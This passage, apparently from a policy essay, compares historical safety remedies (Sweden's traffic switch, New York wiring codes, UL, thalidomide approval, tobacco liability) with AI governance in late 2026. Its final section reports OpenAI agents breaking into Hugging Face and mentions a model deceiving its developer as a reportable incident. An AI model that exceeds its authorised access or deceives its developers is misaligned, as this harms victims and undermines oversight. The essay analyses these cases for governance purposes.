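According to Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, the estimated cost of the change rose from $3.2 million in 1943 to $43 million in 1959 and $120 million by 1967. Much of this increase probably came from the growing number of buses, junctions and signals designed for driving on the left.

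A national commission spent the years after the vote preparing. Its researchers tested whether drivers should practise beforehand and found that practice led them to make more mistakes when they went back to the left. Workers put up new signs early and covered them. They painted the new road markings in white while drivers still followed the old yellow ones. In most of the country, traffic had to stop for only five hours.

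Popular Science reports 157 accidents on the day of the switch, far fewer than usual. According to Baldwin, fatal accidents were well below the seasonal average during the first two months and total accidents were about normal, although more cyclists and moped riders than usual were hurt in the first weeks. Temporary speed limits and nearly 150,000 volunteers at pedestrian crossings helped. Drivers' extra caution soon wore off. The Adam Smith Institute's *When Sweden switched driving lanes* says motor insurance claims fell by 40 percent but returned to their old level within six weeks. Road deaths fell from 1,313 in 1965 to 1,077 in 1967, then slowly rose again.

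These totals do not show whether driving on the right was safer, because the number of cars kept growing. Roesel (2017), in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, compared Sweden with other countries using a statistical method that works backwards from the years after the switch. He told Popular Science that wrong-side steering wheels had raised the risk by about a third, and that an earlier switch would have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966. If the risk was a third higher, a quarter of the deaths, or about 290 a year, were due to the position of the steering wheel. These estimates depend on how well the other countries serve as a comparison for Sweden.

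Sweden's switch to driving on the right is evidence against the pattern of late safety knowledge, because planners identified the main hazard, people acting from habit, and prepared for it before anyone changed sides. But if Roesel is right, the decades of hesitation killed far more people than a poorly prepared switch would have.

### Technologies that people held back from

AI Impacts has studied cases in which people had strong reasons to use a technology but avoided or delayed it. Jeffrey Heninger researched three of them, and Korzekwa (2023) summarises the results in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*. Korzekwa warns that he writes more confidently than he feels.

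One case is geoengineering, such as spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Korzekwa puts the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion. Opponents say nobody has shown it to be safe, but they have stopped small experiments that could provide some of the evidence. Climate scientists avoided the subject until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent member of the field, published a paper on it. Within two years the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold.

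Caution can keep a technology expensive, as it did with nuclear power. The cost of building plants fell until about 1970 as companies gained experience. Regulation and public opposition then raised costs and reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. Korzekwa says safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. He estimates that restrictions on nuclear power have cost some countries tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year.

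In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, which can give an answer sooner than waiting for them to catch the disease. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. The first such trial of a Covid vaccine came only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

Korzekwa suggests that regulators err towards caution because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. This seems right, and it means that slow, careful adoption can also harm people without anyone noticing. His strongest doubt about the three cases is whether anyone was really tempted to go ahead. Society would have gained from faster vaccines or a cooler climate, but it is unclear how much of that gain any company could have kept. AI companies expect to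 keep a lot of the value they create, so restraint may be harder for them.

### Live wires over New York

People adopted electricity without holding back, but they did not wait decades to remedy its dangers. Arc lamps lit part of Broadway from December 1880. They ran on several thousand volts, and lighting companies strung the wires on poles already crowded with telegraph, telephone and fire-alarm lines. The insulation rotted in the weather, and a lighting wire that sagged onto a telegraph wire could make the telegraph wire deadly several streets away.

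A state law of 1884 required companies in New York City to bury their wires by the following year, but most ignored it. In April 1888 a dangling wire on East Broadway killed a boy named Moses Streiffer. On 11 October 1889 John Feeks, a telegraph lineman, touched a live wire above a busy street near City Hall. His body hung in the wires, giving off sparks, while a crowd watched. Mayor Hugh Grant ordered the city to take down unsafe lines. The lighting companies obtained an injunction, but a court lifted it in December. City workers then cut down poles and wires, which left many streets dark.

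Thomas Edison, who sold a competing low-voltage system, argued that burying high-voltage wires would only move the deaths to manholes and houses. George Westinghouse, who sold high-voltage systems, replied that in 1888 electric current had killed five people in the city, compared with 23 killed by lighting gas and 64 by streetcars. His figures gave a sense of scale, but they could not show that electricity was safer, because far more people rode streetcars or used gas than came near a lighting wire.

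Fires worried insurers more than shocks did. In the early 1880s a group of New England insurers counted 23 electrical fires in six months among 65 mills that had installed electric light. They had to pay for the damage, so they wrote rules for wiring and sent inspectors to check it. In 1893 William Merrill, an electrical inspector from Boston, went to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the World's Fair. He persuaded insurers there to pay for a small laboratory, which opened in 1894 and later became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL. Manufacturers sent in products, the laboratory tried to make them fail, and insurers and inspectors used the results to decide what to accept.

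By 1895 the United States had five competing wiring codes. Engineers, insurers and electrical companies met in New York the next year to combine them, and sent a draft to about 1,200 people for comment. The National Electrical Code appeared in 1897. It had no legal force of its own, but insurers could refuse to cover a building that violated it, and cities and states wrote it into law. Its publishers have revised it ever since as new equipment and new kinds of accidents have appeared.

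The remedy came years late for people who worked under Manhattan's overhead wires, but early for households. Only about 8 percent of American homes had electricity in 1907, and half did not have it until the mid-1920s, nearly thirty years after the code. The number of fires the code prevented is hard to estimate because there was no comparable group of buildings without it. Still, electric wiring is probably the best example of a dangerous technology whose makers and insurers agreed on safety rules before most people adopted it. They had time to do so because adoption was slow.

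### How the remedies work

| Remedy | How it works | Evidence that it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent investigation | People who did not make the machine find out why it failed and publish the cause | Farnborough explained the Comet accident within eight months | Starts after a disaster |
| Insurers who inspect | Whoever pays for the damage looks for faults first | Hartford found more than 500,000 boiler defects by 1888 | Reaches only paying customers |
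| Technical codes | Experts agree on sound methods, and governments or insurers enforce them | Boiler explosions fell after the 1852 Act | Rules can become outdated |
| Approval before use | The seller must show that a product is safe | Few American babies suffered from thalidomide | Delays useful products |
| Liability | Victims or governments sue for damages | Tobacco companies paid for some of the harm they caused | Can take decades |
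| Public research | A government pays for studies that no company would fund | The Franklin Institute disproved false theories of explosions | Nobody has to act on the results |
| Safe defaults | The maker switches protection on for everyone | Most web pages now travel encrypted | Needs someone who controls the system |

None of this evidence comes from a controlled experiment, and people usually applied several remedies at once. Some of the clearest evidence is for requiring approval before sale. The American food and drug law of 1906 required honest labels but no proof of safety, so regulators had to prove harm once a product was on sale. In 1937 a company sold a drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid without testing the mixture, which killed more than a hundred people. The following year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

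That law mattered in 1960, when a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the official in charge of the application, kept asking for better data. The drug was already on sale in many other countries, where it caused severe malformations in around 10,000 babies. A small number of American women received it as trial samples, but it never went on general sale in the United States at the time. Because the seller had to show that the drug was safe, the approval requirement protected people from a harm that Kelsey had not predicted.

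Liability usually works more slowly. Bommasani and colleagues describe how research in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, but the largest American tobacco companies did not settle with the states until 1998, when they agreed to pay an estimated $200–240 billion over the first 25 years. Liability can prevent harm only if a company expects to pay, and a manager in 1955 would have retired long before 1998. Nuclear law deals with part of this problem by making the plant's operator responsible regardless of who made the mistake, and by requiring insurance in advance.

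In *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a student article in the *Washington University Law Review*, Lindsey (2026) uses old laws like these to criticise S.B. 1047, a Californian AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He lists the American steamboat acts among regulations that failed to prevent harm until an 1871 law created a central inspection authority. That is too harsh on the 1852 Act, since explosions per mile fell sharply after it. His criticism of the 1838 Act for lacking standards is more convincing.

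Lindsey's example of overreach is a British law of 1865 that required a person with a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle. It also limited speeds to four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament had in mind steam engines of up to fourteen tons, but the law later applied equally to light motor cars, and the restrictions lasted until 1896. Many writers blame it for Britain's late start in car making, though Lindsey says he does not try to prove this. Lawmakers could make the same kind of mistake with AI. S.B. 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, and Lindsey notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon built a very capable model for a reported $6.3 million.

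### What AI has at the end of 2026

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. According to some of them, nobody can rerun history to see what another choice would have done, and a single case proves little. Hatz argues that comparisons are still useful, partly because they can show what won't work. For example, inspectors can't track copies of a program the way they can weigh uranium. The comparisons below are useful in that limited sense.

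California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The European Union's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. These rules resemble accident reporting in aviation and nuclear power. Hatz describes a recommendation that AI developers decide in advance which events count as incidents, and both sets of rules define these events in advance.

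California's definition is narrow, however. A break-in by AI agents that injures nobody might not qualify unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe. The public will see only anonymous summaries. Developers don't have to report how much people use their models, so incident counts will be as hard to interpret as driverless-car crash counts without mileage.

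**Independent investigation.** METR's inquiry into the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face is the closest thing AI has had to the Comet inquiry. METR published its findings the month after the break-in, whereas the official Comet report took more than a year. But METR is a private organisation and cannot force a company to hand over records or answer questions. It also cannot stop anyone from using a model, while the British government was able to ground the Comet. AI companies can largely choose whether to invite investigators in, unlike airlines, whose serious crashes are all investigated by an aviation authority.

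Developers test their own models before release, and some let government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test them too. SB 53 also makes large developers publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. This goes further than the 1906 drug law but not as far as the 1938 one, because no American or British official has to be satisfied before a model goes on sale. China requires companies to register public chatbots with the authorities before release, though its checks deal largely with what the chatbots may say.

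A full approval system would need agreed tests, and AI has few. Chemists could have found the poison in the 1937 medicine with simple tests on animals. For AI agents, developers would have to agree on which tasks to test, how many failures to accept, and how to make sure a model behaves the same way outside tests. Approval could still shift the burden of proof, as it did with thalidomide, but a weak test might give people false confidence.

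**Liability.** California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate protection (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The state acted within four months, much faster than in the tobacco cases. But no established code defines adequate protection, so a court will have to decide what it means. That makes the case much harder than suing a builder who ignored the wiring code.

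The lack of a code also helps explain why AI has no real equivalent of UL. A few start-ups sell insurance for AI agents together with an audit. But insurers set their prices from past losses, and nobody has a long record of losses from agents, whereas the New England mill owners' insurers had 23 fires in six months to learn from. Insurance also works badly for disasters too large for any insurer to cover, which is why governments limit or share the liability for nuclear accidents.

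On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) says in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

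The proposal is more like arms control than a wiring code, because governments would have to trust their rivals to follow it. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states, came into effect a month after the scientists met at Asilomar. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under international control, but the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance and refused. According to one study in Hatz's review, the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers felt vulnerable and saw a shared interest in limits.

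The British compact so far has no agreed text, signatories or way to check compliance. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, which could leave Britain waiting for other countries. American cities began enforcing wiring rules without waiting for an international agreement, and governments could likewise require incident reports or outside investigations of AI companies under their jurisdiction.
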